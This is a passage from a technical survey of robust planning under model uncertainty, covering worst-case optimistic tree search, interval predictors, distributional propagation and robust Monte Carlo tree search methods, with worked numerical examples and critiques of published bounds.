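$$\max_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{n}\gamma^nR_n^{\,j},$$

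where $R_n^{\,j}$ is the reward at step $n$ under structure $j$. For the moment, this formula ignores the uncertainty about the coefficients within each structure. The planner can include it by using the worst reward that each structure allows at every step.

Planning separately for each structure and then comparing the results does not solve this problem. Suppose the other vehicle will either turn off or continue straight ahead, and the car can go, creep forward or wait:

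| Action | Other vehicle turns off | Other vehicle continues | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Creep forward | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best plan is to go under the first structure and to creep forward under the second. Choosing the safer of these two guarantees 2. Waiting guarantees 6, but a planner that optimises for each structure separately never considers it, because it is not the best plan for either. The minimum also has to apply to the whole sequence of actions, because the other driver follows one route throughout. Leurent and colleagues therefore search over complete action sequences and simulate each one under every surviving structure.

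## Searching over action sequences when parameters are unknown

A search over action sequences simulates forwards from the system's current state, so it can ignore states that the system will never reach. Dynamic programming updates the value of every state in each sweep, which is impossible in traffic, for example, where each vehicle has two position coordinates, a speed and a heading. Four vehicles have 16 variables, and a grid with ten values per variable has $10^{16}$ cells.

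Forward search is difficult because there are so many possible action sequences. With three actions, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps, so the planner has to choose a tiny fraction of them to simulate.

### Expanding the most promising leaf

Hren and Munos (2008), in *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems*, proposed a rule for a single known model without chance. The planner builds a tree whose root is the current state. Each branch is an action, and each node is the state that a sequence of actions leads to. Expanding a leaf means simulating every action from it. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a leaf $i$ at depth $d$ has a lower and an upper value,

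$$u_i=\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t r_t,\qquad b_i=u_i+\frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting all later rewards to 0 gives the lower value $u$, and setting them all to 1 gives the upper value $b$. Each inner node takes the highest $u$ and the highest $b$ among its children. The planner keeps expanding the leaf with the highest $b$. When time runs out, it takes the action at the root with the highest $u$.

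Suppose $\gamma=0.8$, and going left gives a reward of 1 while going right gives 0.2. The upper values are 5 and 4.2, so the planner expands the left leaf. If the two actions from there give rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, the new leaves have upper values of 4.44 and 4.28. Both exceed 4.2, so the planner continues on the left for now.

The rule limits the planner's *regret*, the value it loses by taking its chosen first action instead of the best one. Let $v$ be the value of the best sequence. Some leaf always lies on that sequence, so the highest $b$ is never below $v$. A leaf expanded at depth $d$ therefore has

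$$u_i=b_i-\frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ v-\frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lower bounds on value never decrease as the tree grows, so the action chosen at the end is worth at least as much as any lower bound found earlier in the search. The regret is at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest expanded leaf.

The same inequality shows that the planner expands only near-optimal leaves. If their number at depth $d$ grows like $\kappa^d$, then $n$ expansions reach a depth of about $\log n/\log\kappa$, and the regret is of order

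$$n^{-\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\log\kappa}}.$$

$\kappa$ lies between 1 and the number of actions $K$. If $\kappa=1$, the regret falls exponentially with $n$. Searching the tree level by level corresponds to $\kappa=K$. At $\gamma=0.9$, halving the error takes about 6.6 more levels. With three actions, that requires about 1,400 times as many expansions in a level-by-level search, but only 3.3 times as many if $\kappa=1.2$. Optimistic planning loses this advantage if almost all sequences are equally good. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Leurent and Maillard) describes optimistic planning as the first algorithm in its family with a polynomial regret bound, though only for deterministic systems.

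### Simulating every model along each sequence

Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, extended the method to a finite list of $M$ deterministic models. Each node now holds $M$ states, one for each model, all reached by the same actions. At a leaf, the planner adds up the rewards under each model and takes the lowest total:

$$u_i=\min_{m}\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t r_t^{m},\qquad b_i=u_i+\frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

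From there the algorithm is unchanged. It maximises both values back to the root and expands the leaf with the highest $b$.

The same model applies throughout a run, so the set of models is generally not rectangular. Leurent and colleagues therefore rule out planners that build a trajectory by picking one promising successor at a time. They instead use a tree to compare totals for complete runs, each under a single model.

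The regret proof also carries over, because $u_i$ and $b_i$ still bracket the best worst-case return of any sequence that passes through the node. Leurent and colleagues assume that, at every sufficiently large depth, at most a proportion $c\,\epsilon^{q}$ of the sequences are within $\epsilon$ of the best robust value. This gives $\kappa=K\gamma^{q}$ and the same rate as before. Each expansion takes more computation, since it simulates $K$ actions under $M$ models. With enough expansions, the planner comes as close as desired to the best worst-case return of any action sequence.

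### Why the minimum must come last

Planning separately for each model can miss the best robust plan, as in the intersection example. If the planner builds a separate tree for each model and takes the minimum at the root, it also gets wrong values. Suppose the planner can take action $b$, or take action $a$ and then choose between $c$ and $d$. The total returns, without discounting, are:

| Sequence | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
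|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, then $d$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the tree for model 1, the best continuation after $a$ is $c$, so $a$ is worth 1. In the tree for model 2, the best continuation is $d$, and $a$ is again worth 1. The minimum of the two values is 1, so the planner ranks $a$ above $b$. But the two values rely on different continuations. Every fixed sequence that starts with $a$ guarantees 0, and $b$ is the best choice among fixed sequences.

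Taking the minimum at each leaf gives $a$ the correct value of 0. Taking it later in the calculation can make the value too high but never too low, because a continuation chosen separately for each model does at least as well as one chosen for all of them. The calculated value can therefore be higher than the return that any sequence guarantees.

### Fixed sequences and policies that react

The value of 1 is correct if the first step after $a$ reveals which model is true, for example because the system moves left under model 1 and right under model 2. A policy that takes $a$, observes the movement and then chooses $c$ or $d$ earns 1 under both models. A planner that considers only fixed sequences still takes $b$ and earns 0.4. The uncertainty set is the same in both cases, so the extra caution comes entirely from restricting the plan to a fixed sequence.

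Randomising would help even without the observation, as it can with state-rectangular sets. Taking $a$ and then choosing $c$ or $d$ with equal probability earns 0.5 on average under either model.

Replanning after every step recovers only part of the loss. After taking $a$, the robot could use what it saw to choose the right continuation. But it takes $b$, because the value of $a$ does not include the benefit of what it would learn.

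Planning over policies that react to outcomes requires a much larger search than planning over fixed action sequences. With two actions and two distinguishable outcomes at each step, there are 32 fixed five-step sequences but about 2.1 billion deterministic reacting policies. *Optimistic Planning for Markov Decision Processes* avoids listing these policies by including outcomes as branches of the search tree, and gives a regret bound for them when the probabilities are known. For a finite list of deterministic models, a planner could group the models that predict the same next observation and choose a separate continuation for each group. This is harder with noisy observations because the groups overlap.

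A remedy that takes less computation is to build feedback into each action. In the 2020 method of Leurent and colleagues, each action selects a feedback controller of the form $u=-K_ax+u_a$, so the control responds to the state even though the sequence of controllers is fixed. This can correct small deviations from the planned path, but it does not let the planner switch to another sequence in response to new information.

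### Bounding all future states

A friction coefficient between 0.25 and 0.35 has infinitely many possible values, so the planner cannot simulate them all, and simulating only a sample might miss the worst case. Interval prediction instead calculates a lower bound $\underline x$ and an upper bound $\overline x$ on every coordinate of the future state. The bounds hold for every coefficient in the confidence region and every disturbance within known limits.

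The simplest predictor bounds the rate of change by interval arithmetic. Leurent, Efimov and colleagues (2019), in *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, show how this fails with the system

$$\dot x=-\theta x+\omega,\qquad 0.5\le\theta\le1.5,\quad -0.1\le\omega\le0.1,$$

which starts between 1.0 and 1.1. The coefficient may change over time, but the system always decays towards a small neighbourhood of zero. While both bounds are positive, $-\theta x$ lies between $-1.5\,\overline x$ and $-0.5\,\underline x$, so the simple predictor uses

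$$\dot{\underline x}=-1.5\,\overline x-0.1,\qquad \dot{\overline x}=-0.5\,\underline x+0.1.$$

The lower bound thus falls at a speed that only a state at the upper bound could have. Once the lower bound is negative, the same arithmetic makes the upper bound rise at a rate of $-1.5\,\underline x+0.1$, and the width $w$ of the interval follows

$$\dot w=1.5\,w+0.2.$$

By time 5, the predicted interval runs from about −416 to 416, although the state can only be between −0.16 and 0.27. Better data would not fix this, because the width would still grow according to $\dot w=w+0.2$ even if $\theta$ were known to be exactly 1. A planner using these bounds would soon predict a possible collision on every route.

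### A predictor that uses the stable part

The improved predictor of Leurent and colleagues separates a known central matrix from the uncertain deviations:

$$A(\theta)=A_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta A_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

It applies $A_0$ to each bound separately and uses interval arithmetic only for the deviations. Write $z^+=\max(z,0)$ and $z^-=\max(-z,0)$ for each entry of a vector or matrix, and let $\Delta A_+$ and $\Delta A_-$ be the sums of the $\Delta A_i^+$ and the $\Delta A_i^-$. With control $u$ and disturbance $\omega$, the bounds follow

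$$\dot{\underline x}=A_0\underline x-\Delta A_+\underline x^--\Delta A_-\overline x^++Bu+D^+\underline\omega-D^-\overline\omega,$$

$$\dot{\overline x}=A_0\overline x+\Delta A_+\overline x^++\Delta A_-\underline x^-+Bu+D^+\overline\omega-D^-\underline\omega.$$

In the example, taking $A_0=-1.5$ leaves a deviation between 0 and 1. While the lower bound is positive, it falls as $\dot{\underline x}=-1.5\,\underline x-0.1$, just as the lowest possible state does. The upper bound likewise moves as the highest possible state does, and the interval settles at −0.2 to 0.2.

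The bounds are valid if $A_0$ is *Metzler*, meaning it has no negative entries off its diagonal. The gap $e=x-\underline x$ starts with no negative coordinate. Its rate of change is $A_0e$ plus a non-negative remainder, because the lower equation uses the smallest possible contribution from the deviations and disturbances. If one coordinate of $e$ reaches zero while the others are non-negative, its rate of change can't be negative, so no coordinate ever becomes negative. The same argument works for the upper bound.

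Many systems that are not in this form can be converted to it. If $A_0$ has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, a change of coordinates makes it diagonal. Converting the bounds back to the original coordinates makes them somewhat looser.

The improved predictor can still be unstable. If the example is centred on $\theta=1$, with deviations of ±0.5, the interval's width eventually grows by 0.2 per unit of time instead of settling. Narrower deviations restore stability, so more data do help this predictor. Leurent and colleagues give matrix inequalities that guarantee stability and can be checked numerically. In their later work on control under constraints, they choose the control from the predicted bounds to keep both bounds near the target. The planner then accepts only controls that keep the whole interval within the permitted states.

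### A return the planner can guarantee

For each step $k$ of an action sequence $\mathbf a$, the planner takes the lowest reward anywhere in the predicted box:

$$\underline R_k(\mathbf a)=\min_{\underline x_k\le x\le\overline x_k}R(x),\qquad \hat V(\mathbf a)=\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\underline R_k(\mathbf a).$$

This pessimistic value $\hat V(\mathbf a)$ never exceeds the sequence's true robust value $V^r(\mathbf a)$. Take any coefficients in the confidence region and any disturbance within its limits. The resulting state $x_k$ lies in the box at every step, so $R(x_k)\ge\underline R_k(\mathbf a)$. Multiplying by $\gamma^k$ and adding up gives

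$$\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^kR(x_k)\ \ge\ \hat V(\mathbf a).$$

This holds for every permitted model and disturbance, including the worst ones, so $\hat V(\mathbf a)\le V^r(\mathbf a)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence region contains the true coefficients, and the expected return on the true system is then at least $V^r(\mathbf a)$. As with any confidence region, choosing the sequence with the highest $\hat V$ does not weaken the guarantee. If no box along the chosen sequence touches an obstacle, the system will not hit one at those steps.

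A fixed action sequence determines how the two bounds evolve, so the planner can treat the pair $(\underline x,\overline x)$ as the state of a deterministic system and use ordinary optimistic planning. After each real step, it updates the confidence region and plans again.

The guarantee can be much lower than the robust value, for three reasons. First, a box contains combinations of coordinates that no model produces, such as a car that has travelled far but is moving slowly. Second, the predictor lets the coefficients change at every moment, even if they are actually constant. In the example above, a constant $\theta$ can bring the state down only to −0.11 at time 5, not −0.16. Third, the planner may use a different worst model for each step. Suppose another car blocks a junction for one step, which could be the third, fourth or fifth depending on its speed. The robot earns 1 for every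 step the junction is clear. Over five steps it earns 4 whatever the other car's speed, but the pessimistic value is 2, because the box covers the junction in all three steps.

### How far the plan can be from the optimum

For the 2020 method, Leurent and colleagues bound the difference between the value of the best action sequence, $V(\mathbf a^*)$, and the pessimistic value of the sequence found after $n$ expansions. The theorem has two conditions:

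1. The reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states.
2. Once there are enough data, the estimated matrix $\hat A$ always satisfies the following inequality for some fixed positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q_0$ and some $\rho>0$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\hat A^{\mathsf T}P+P\hat A+Q_0&P|D|\\|D|^{\mathsf T}P&-\rho I\end{bmatrix}\prec0.$$

The second condition means that the estimated system is stable and that bounded disturbances have a bounded effect. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem then gives

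$$V(\mathbf a^*)-\hat V(\mathbf a_n)\ \le\ \Delta_\omega+O\!\left(\frac{\beta^2}{\lambda_{\min}(G)}\right)+O\!\left(n^{-\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\log\kappa}}\right).$$

The first term comes from guarding against disturbances, and more data cannot remove it. The second comes from errors in the coefficients, where $\beta$ and $G$ define the confidence ellipsoid. The third comes from stopping the search early. If the system's motion keeps providing information about every coefficient, Leurent and colleagues replace the second term with one of order $\log(N^{d/2}/\delta)/N$ for $N$ measurements and $d$ coefficients. In that case, only the true system needs to satisfy the stability condition.

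The square in the second term is too optimistic. With a true friction coefficient of 0.30, a thrust of 0.30 and no disturbance, the earlier vehicle with $\dot v=-\theta v+u$ stays at a speed of 1. If the coefficient could be as high as 0.349, the worst long-run speed is 0.86, a drop of 0.14. Halving the error from 0.049 to 0.0245 reduces the drop to 0.076. If the reward is the speed, the loss therefore roughly halves with the error instead of falling to a quarter. The proof assumes that the size of the bounds is at most twice the width of the interval, which is false for an interval such as 10 to 10.1. A term proportional to $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(G)}$ would fit the example and would fall roughly as $1/\sqrt N$.

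Both conditions exclude common navigation problems. A reward that drops to zero on collision is not Lipschitz, and the position of a vehicle driven by constant forces does not return to a fixed point. The lower bound $\hat V\le V^r$ holds without either condition, so the planner's safety guarantee applies even when there is no bound on how much return it loses.

### Propagating learned distributions along a tree

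*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) also searches over fixed control sequences, but here the equations of motion are known and may be nonlinear, while the distributions of the starting state and the noise are unknown. The planner uses samples of both to look for a sequence that keeps the probability of being in an obstacle below a limit at every step and ends in the target with high probability.

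Each node of the tree holds a Wasserstein ball of possible distributions for the state, centred on a distribution with a few points. To build the ball at the root, the planner divides the region covered by some of the samples into cells, counts how many of the remaining samples fall in each cell, and computes exact binomial intervals for the cell probabilities. It makes the radius large enough for the ball to contain every distribution that fits these intervals, and separately bounds the probability of landing outside the region.

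Moving the ball forward one step takes little computation because the planner only applies the equations of motion to each point and multiplies the radius by the equations' Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch distances. To check a node, the planner finds the highest probability of hitting an obstacle by moving points into the obstacle, nearest first, until the radius is used up.

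As with the simple interval predictor, the bounds can grow far faster than the real uncertainty. One test problem, a tractor with a trailer, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.21 and needs about 90 steps, so the initial radius would grow by a factor of about 28 million, even before noise is added. Figueiredo and colleagues solve this by starting new trees from nodes of earlier ones. At each new root, the planner simulates fresh samples through the whole control sequence so far and learns a new, smaller ball. With a new root about every nine steps, the radius grows only by a factor of about 5.6 between roots.

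The planner divides its permitted error probability among the stages, so any sequence it returns meets the requirements with the chosen overall confidence. With unlimited samples and stages, it will eventually find a valid sequence, provided that some sequence meets the requirements with a margin and the noise has sufficiently light tails.

In tests on five simulated problems with 20 trials each, the planner succeeded in every trial, taking an average of 0.08 seconds on the easiest problem and 56 seconds on the tractor problem. Without new roots, it never succeeded, even with the same total number of search steps. Part of this difference may be due to the larger samples used in later stages. A competing planner that simulates 1,000 particles for every extension succeeded in all trials on one problem, in 80% and 85% on two others, and in none on the remaining two. On the tractor problem, it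 reached the two-minute time limit in every trial.

None of the returned plans hit an obstacle in 5,000 simulated runs, although the requirements allowed a positive probability of collision, so some of the caution was probably unnecessary. The method needs a reasonably tight Lipschitz constant and many noise samples, and the number of samples rises quickly with the dimension of the state. New samples shrink the ball only because the planner can simulate the true equations. If the equations contained an unknown friction coefficient, simulating more runs with the wrong value would not correct it.

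## Sampled search trees with worst-case backups

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) uses sampling to plan reactions to chance outcomes without listing every policy. It builds a tree of alternating actions and outcomes, exploring only the outcomes that a simulator produces. Replacing its averages with worst-case backups gives a robust planner. But the simulator runs the nominal model, so it mostly samples likely outcomes, while the worst case may depend on rare ones.

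### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The root of the tree is the current state. Until its time runs out, the planner repeats four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, choose an action at each node and draw the next state from the simulator, until the path reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand: add that state to the tree.
3. Simulate: from there, follow a simple policy, such as random actions, and record the return.
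4. Back up: use this return to update the value of every action on the path.

Selection has to balance actions that look good against actions that the planner has rarely tried. Under UCT, a rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, the planner picks the action with the highest

$$\hat Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the action's average return so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, action A has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries, and action B has averaged 0.5 over 20. With $c=1$ the bonuses are 0.24 and 0.48, so the planner tries B next.

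The ordinary backup is a running average. The simulator produces each successor about as often as the nominal model implies, so the planner can estimate nominal values without using transition probabilities explicitly.

### What a worst-case backup needs

A running average mixes the successors' values, so the planner cannot reweight them afterwards. A robust planner has to keep a separate value for each successor and solve the inner minimisation over them. The planners below mostly use total variation balls, whose radius $\rho$ is the amount of probability that nature may move (half the L1 radius).

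Reweighting the samples accounts only for sampled outcomes. Suppose an action succeeds with nominal probability 0.98, for a value of 1, and otherwise fails, for a value of 0. With $\rho=0.1$ the failure probability can be as high as 0.12, so the robust value is 0.88. But 20 samples contain no failure about 67% of the time, and a planner that only reweights its samples then computes a robust value of 1. Missing the failure causes an error of 0.12 in the robust value, compared with 0.02 in an ordinary average, because the worst case adds the full radius $\rho$ to the probability of the missing outcome.

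Robust Sparse Sampling uses a worst-case assumption about unseen outcomes. Robust-Power-UCT optimises over the full list of states, and CAR-MCTS calculates how much the unseen outcomes could matter.

### Robust Sparse Sampling

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) builds on sparse sampling, a simpler relative of MCTS that Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 2002. In sparse sampling, the planner draws $C$ successors for every action in the current state, with no selection step. It does the same from each successor, stops after $H$ levels, and then calculates values from the bottom of the tree to the top. The paper's algorithm, Robust Sparse Sampling (RSS), replaces the average at each level with a worst case.

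To handle unseen outcomes, Shazman and colleagues assume that the problem has a *fail state*, which pays nothing and which the system never leaves under any model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worse. Nature's most damaging move is then always to take $\rho$ of the probability from the best successors and give it to the fail state. In dual form, the backup is

$$\hat Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\eta\ge0}\Bigl\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\bigl(\eta-\hat V(s_i')\bigr)^+\Bigr\}.$$

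The best $\eta$ is either zero or a sampled value, so the planner only has to sort the samples. For example, five samples worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 have an average of 0.6. With $\rho=0.2$, nature moves the top fifth to the fail state, which lowers the average to $(0.8+0.6+0.5+0.2)/5=0.42$. The formula gives the same result at $\eta=0.8$.

The assumption can be very pessimistic because it lets every action lead to the fail state, even those that cannot. The planner behaves as if the discount factor were at most $\gamma(1-\rho)$, so no state can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, that limit is about 9.2, whereas nominal values can reach 100. Shazman and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the radius depends on the state and action, and which uses ordinary averages wherever the model is reliable.

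With few samples, the robust estimate also tends to be too high. The planner picks the $\eta$ that best suits its samples, which is the selection effect that makes an optimised plan look better than it is. Suppose successors are worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and $\rho=0.5$, so the true worst case is 0. With $C=2$, both samples are worth 1 a quarter of the time. The planner computes 0.5 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its average estimate is 0.125.

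The computation RSS needs does not depend on the number of states, and RSS requires only a simulator, so it also works with continuous states. But the computation grows exponentially with the horizon, because the bottom level has $(|A|C)^H$ nodes. With four actions and three levels, a decision takes 584 samples if $C=2$ and 4,368 if $C=4$. Sorting adds only a logarithmic factor at each node. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) reports that RSS with four actions and $C=2$ took less than 1 ms per decision with one level and more than 200 ms with five, and hit the 20-second limit with six. The sixth level multiplies the number of samples by only about eight, so the size of the tree does not fully explain the increase from five levels to six.

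Shazman and colleagues prove that, for any $\epsilon$, large enough $H$ and $C$ give a policy whose robust value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, separate total variation balls for each state and action, a radius known in advance, and the fail state. The theorem's settings are far too large to run. For $\gamma=0.9$, four actions, $\rho=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, they are 22 levels and almost 400 million samples of each action at each node. The printed constants are also too small to guarantee an error of $\epsilon$, since the last line of the proof bounds the error by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is 3 in the example, where no state can have a robust value above about 3.6.

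The required sample size also contains a factor of $1/\rho^2$, which grows as the uncertainty set shrinks. This factor is an artefact of the proof, which allows $\eta$ up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$ although the best $\eta$ never exceeds the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Shazman and colleagues tested 3 levels with $C=50$ and 5 levels with $C=10$, so the theorem does not cover their runs.

### Robust-Power-UCT

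*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) presents Robust-Power-UCT, a planner that keeps the selective search of MCTS. It draws successors from the nominal model, records how often each one occurs, and puts an uncertainty set around the observed frequencies. The set can be a total variation, KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball. An action's value is its worst-case reward plus the discounted worst-case average of its successors' values. Unlike RSS, the planner also allows for errors in the reward distribution.

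The planner must also combine the values of a node's actions into one value for the node. Averaging over all visits gives a result that is too low, because some of those visits were only exploration. Taking the maximum favours actions with lucky errors. Dam and colleagues use a *power mean*, which lies in between:

$$\hat V(s)=\Bigl(\sum_{a}\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,\hat Q(s,a)^p\Bigr)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge1.$$

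Suppose the planner has tried one action 30 times and values it at 0.8, and has tried another 10 times and values it at 0.2. The power mean of these values, weighted by the number of tries, is 0.65 for $p=1$ (the ordinary weighted average) and 0.70 for $p=2$, and it approaches 0.8 as $p$ grows.

The exploration bonus differs from that of UCT too. It divides a power of $N(s)$ by a power of $N(s,a)$, and the exponents have to satisfy a list of conditions that link each level of the tree to the next. One choice that satisfies them for $p\le2$ is

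$$c\,\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}}.$$

After 100 visits and with $c=1$, an action tried 80 times gets a bonus of 0.35 and one tried 20 times gets 0.71. The numerator grows much faster than the logarithm in UCT, so the planner returns to rarely tried actions more often than UCT does. These returns are needed because values deeper in the tree keep changing during the search, and an action may have looked bad early because the estimates below it were inaccurate.

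Dam and colleagues prove that after $n$ simulations the average estimate at the root is within a constant times $n^{-1/2}$ of its limit. Ordinary MCTS converges at the same rate. The result requires bounded rewards, a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair, and a single best action at each node, separated by a gap from the next best. In planning, this gap is often small.

The constant is unknown. Dam and colleagues say their analysis does not show how it depends on the number of states or actions or on the depth, so a planner cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop. The limit is the robust value of a tree of fixed depth whose leaves have the values of the simple policy used for simulation, which is not quite the optimal robust value. If that policy is poor, an error remains at the leaves however long the search runs, though discounting reduces its effect at the root.

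Robust-Power-UCT treats unseen outcomes differently depending on the uncertainty set. With a KL or chi-squared ball, a rare failure does not affect the backup until it first occurs in a simulation. With a total variation ball, each backup covers every state, including those not yet sampled, and takes on the order of $|S|\log|S|$ operations.

### Bounding what the tree leaves out

Massas and Indelman's planner, CAR-MCTS (certified anytime robust MCTS), needs neither the fail state nor the full list of states. It tracks the probability that its tree does not yet cover and computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the missing part. It plans over a finite number of steps without discounting.

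Take a fixed policy with $H$ steps left, and any model $P$ in the uncertainty set. Let $m_j(P)$ be the probability that a run is still inside the sampled tree at step $j$, where the current step is $j=0$. Let $\hat V(P)$ be the expected reward from the part of each run that stays inside. The planner does not rescale the probabilities inside the tree to sum to one, so $\hat V(P)$ simply leaves out everything that happens elsewhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each missing step adds at least 0 and at most 1. The policy's full value $V(P)$ therefore satisfies

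$$\hat V(P)\ \le\ V(P)\ \le\ \hat V(P)+\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\bigl(1-m_j(P)\bigr).$$

The left inequality holds for every model, so the lowest $V$ is at least as high as the lowest $\hat V$. For the other direction, take the model with the lowest $\hat V$. The robust value cannot exceed the policy's value under that model, which is at most $\hat V$ plus the missing probability. Writing $V^r$ and $\hat V^r$ for the two minima, we get

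$$0\ \le\ V^{r}-\hat V^{r}\ \le\ H-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}m_j(P).$$

Suppose there are three steps left. The policy earns its first reward in the current state, so the tree covers that step completely. The sampled successors have a total nominal probability of 0.95, and nature can move 0.05 out of the tree, so at least 0.90 remains inside. At the next level, the sampled successors of each state cover 0.94, or at least 0.89 after nature moves 0.05, so at least $0.90\times0.89$, or about 0.80, remains. The rewards outside the tree add at most $0+0.1+0.2=0.3$. If the worst-case value inside the tree is 1.5, the policy's robust value is between 1.5 and 1.8.

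The samples only determine which states are in the tree, so the bound holds whichever states are sampled, although an unlucky search gives a wide interval. The interval never widens as the tree grows. Massas and Indelman do not need rectangularity for this result, and the policy can come from any method. But the planner must find the minima over the set, which can be hard when the set links states. It also needs the nominal probability of each sampled successor, which many simulators do not provide.

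### Pruning and stopping

To bound the best achievable robust value, Massas and Indelman assume rectangularity and allow the worst-case parameters to be chosen independently at each node of the tree. For each action, the planner computes two robust backups, one for a lower bound and one for an upper bound. It groups all unsampled successors into a single state, which it assigns the lowest possible value for the lower bound and the highest possible value for the upper bound.

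For example, suppose an action pays nothing now and leaves two steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so every successor is worth between 0 and 2. The planner has found one successor worth 1.5, with nominal probability 0.6, and one worth 1.0, with nominal probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is outside the tree, and $\rho=0.1$. For the lower bound, nature moves 0.1 from the best successor to the outside state, which counts as 0. The result is $0.5\times1.5+0.3\times1.0=1.05$. For the upper bound, the outside state counts as 2, so nature moves its 0.1 to the successor worth 1.0. The result is $0.6\times1.5+0.4\times1.0=1.30$. Call this action A, and suppose it has two rivals:

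| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.15 |

B cannot be better than A, so the planner prunes it and everything below it. C might still be the best. In each simulation, the planner follows the action with the highest upper bound, which is still A. Suppose it finds another successor of A, worth 1.2 with nominal probability 0.099, so that the successors not yet found have a total nominal probability of only 0.001. A's bounds become 1.17 and 1.27. The lower bound exceeds C's upper bound, so A is certain to be the best action at the root, and the planner stops.

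A's interval is still 0.10 wide at that point, even though only one outcome in a thousand is missing, because nature can move probability equal to the whole radius to an outcome the planner has not seen. The interval closes only once the planner has sampled every possible successor, or the tree contains one as bad as the worst imaginable outcome. Exact answers therefore take a lot of computation when actions have many successors, but as the example shows, the planner may not need an exact answer to choose an action.

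If the budget runs out first, CAR-MCTS returns the action with the highest robust value inside the tree, together with its bounds. This is sensible when the lowest reward is zero, because the value inside the tree is then also the lower bound. When rewards can be negative, the value inside the tree still treats unsampled outcomes as worth 0, which favours actions that the planner has barely explored. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound would avoid this.

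Massas and Indelman tested the bounds on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. They expanded the tree of a fixed policy in 50 separate runs, and the exact robust value always stayed between the bounds. On grids from 4-by-4 to 16-by-16, with 100 to 200 simulations, the planner often proved its choice optimal in about half or more of its decisions. With 500 to 1,000 simulations, it did so in nearly all decisions over much of the tested range. The share of pruned branches tended to fall as the share of proven decisions rose, because a search that ends early has less time to prune.

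The proof of optimality applies only within the lookahead horizon. An agent that replans at every step with a horizon of five steps may choose the best first action for those five steps and still move away from a goal ten steps off.

### Time and memory

Massas and Indelman varied the number of states from 100 to over a million, using square grids in which any action could lead to any state. The planners looked five steps ahead and had a budget of 80 simulations per decision. CAR-MCTS took 5 to 6 ms at every size. Dam and colleagues' Robust-Power-UCT was faster on the smallest grid, at 2.1 ms, but took 11.6 seconds on the largest. Its memory use rose to 152 MB, while CAR-MCTS stayed at about 0.2 MB. Each setting had only five runs, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. CAR-MCTS sorts only the successors it has sampled, while Robust-Power-UCT processes all the states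 at each backup.

Search depth affected computation time much less. In a separate test on a 100-by-100 grid with 20 simulations per decision, the time for Robust-Power-UCT stayed roughly constant as the lookahead grew from 1 to 10 steps, while the time for CAR-MCTS rose gradually but remained in the tens of milliseconds. Both planners sample a fixed number of paths, so a deeper search only makes each path longer.

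The planner is fast on a huge grid because it ignores most outcomes, but this also widens the interval between its bounds, so it may not be able to prove its decision optimal. Massas and Indelman give no bounds for the million-state test, but 80 simulations cannot cover a million successors. With the test's radius of 0.1, nature can therefore move at least 0.1 of the probability out of the tree at every step. For a policy whose runs last all five steps, the missing part is at least $0.1+0.19+0.27+0.34=0.9$ times the highest reward.

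### An adversary that reweights beliefs

All three planners treat the models in the uncertainty set as equally relevant. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, start instead with a finite list of models and a prior probability $b_i$ for each. They accept that the prior is probably wrong, so they let an adversary change it within limits. Their planner, RAMCP (Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning), looks for

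$$\max_\pi\ \min_{b'\in\mathcal B}\ \sum_i b_i'\,V_i^{\pi},$$

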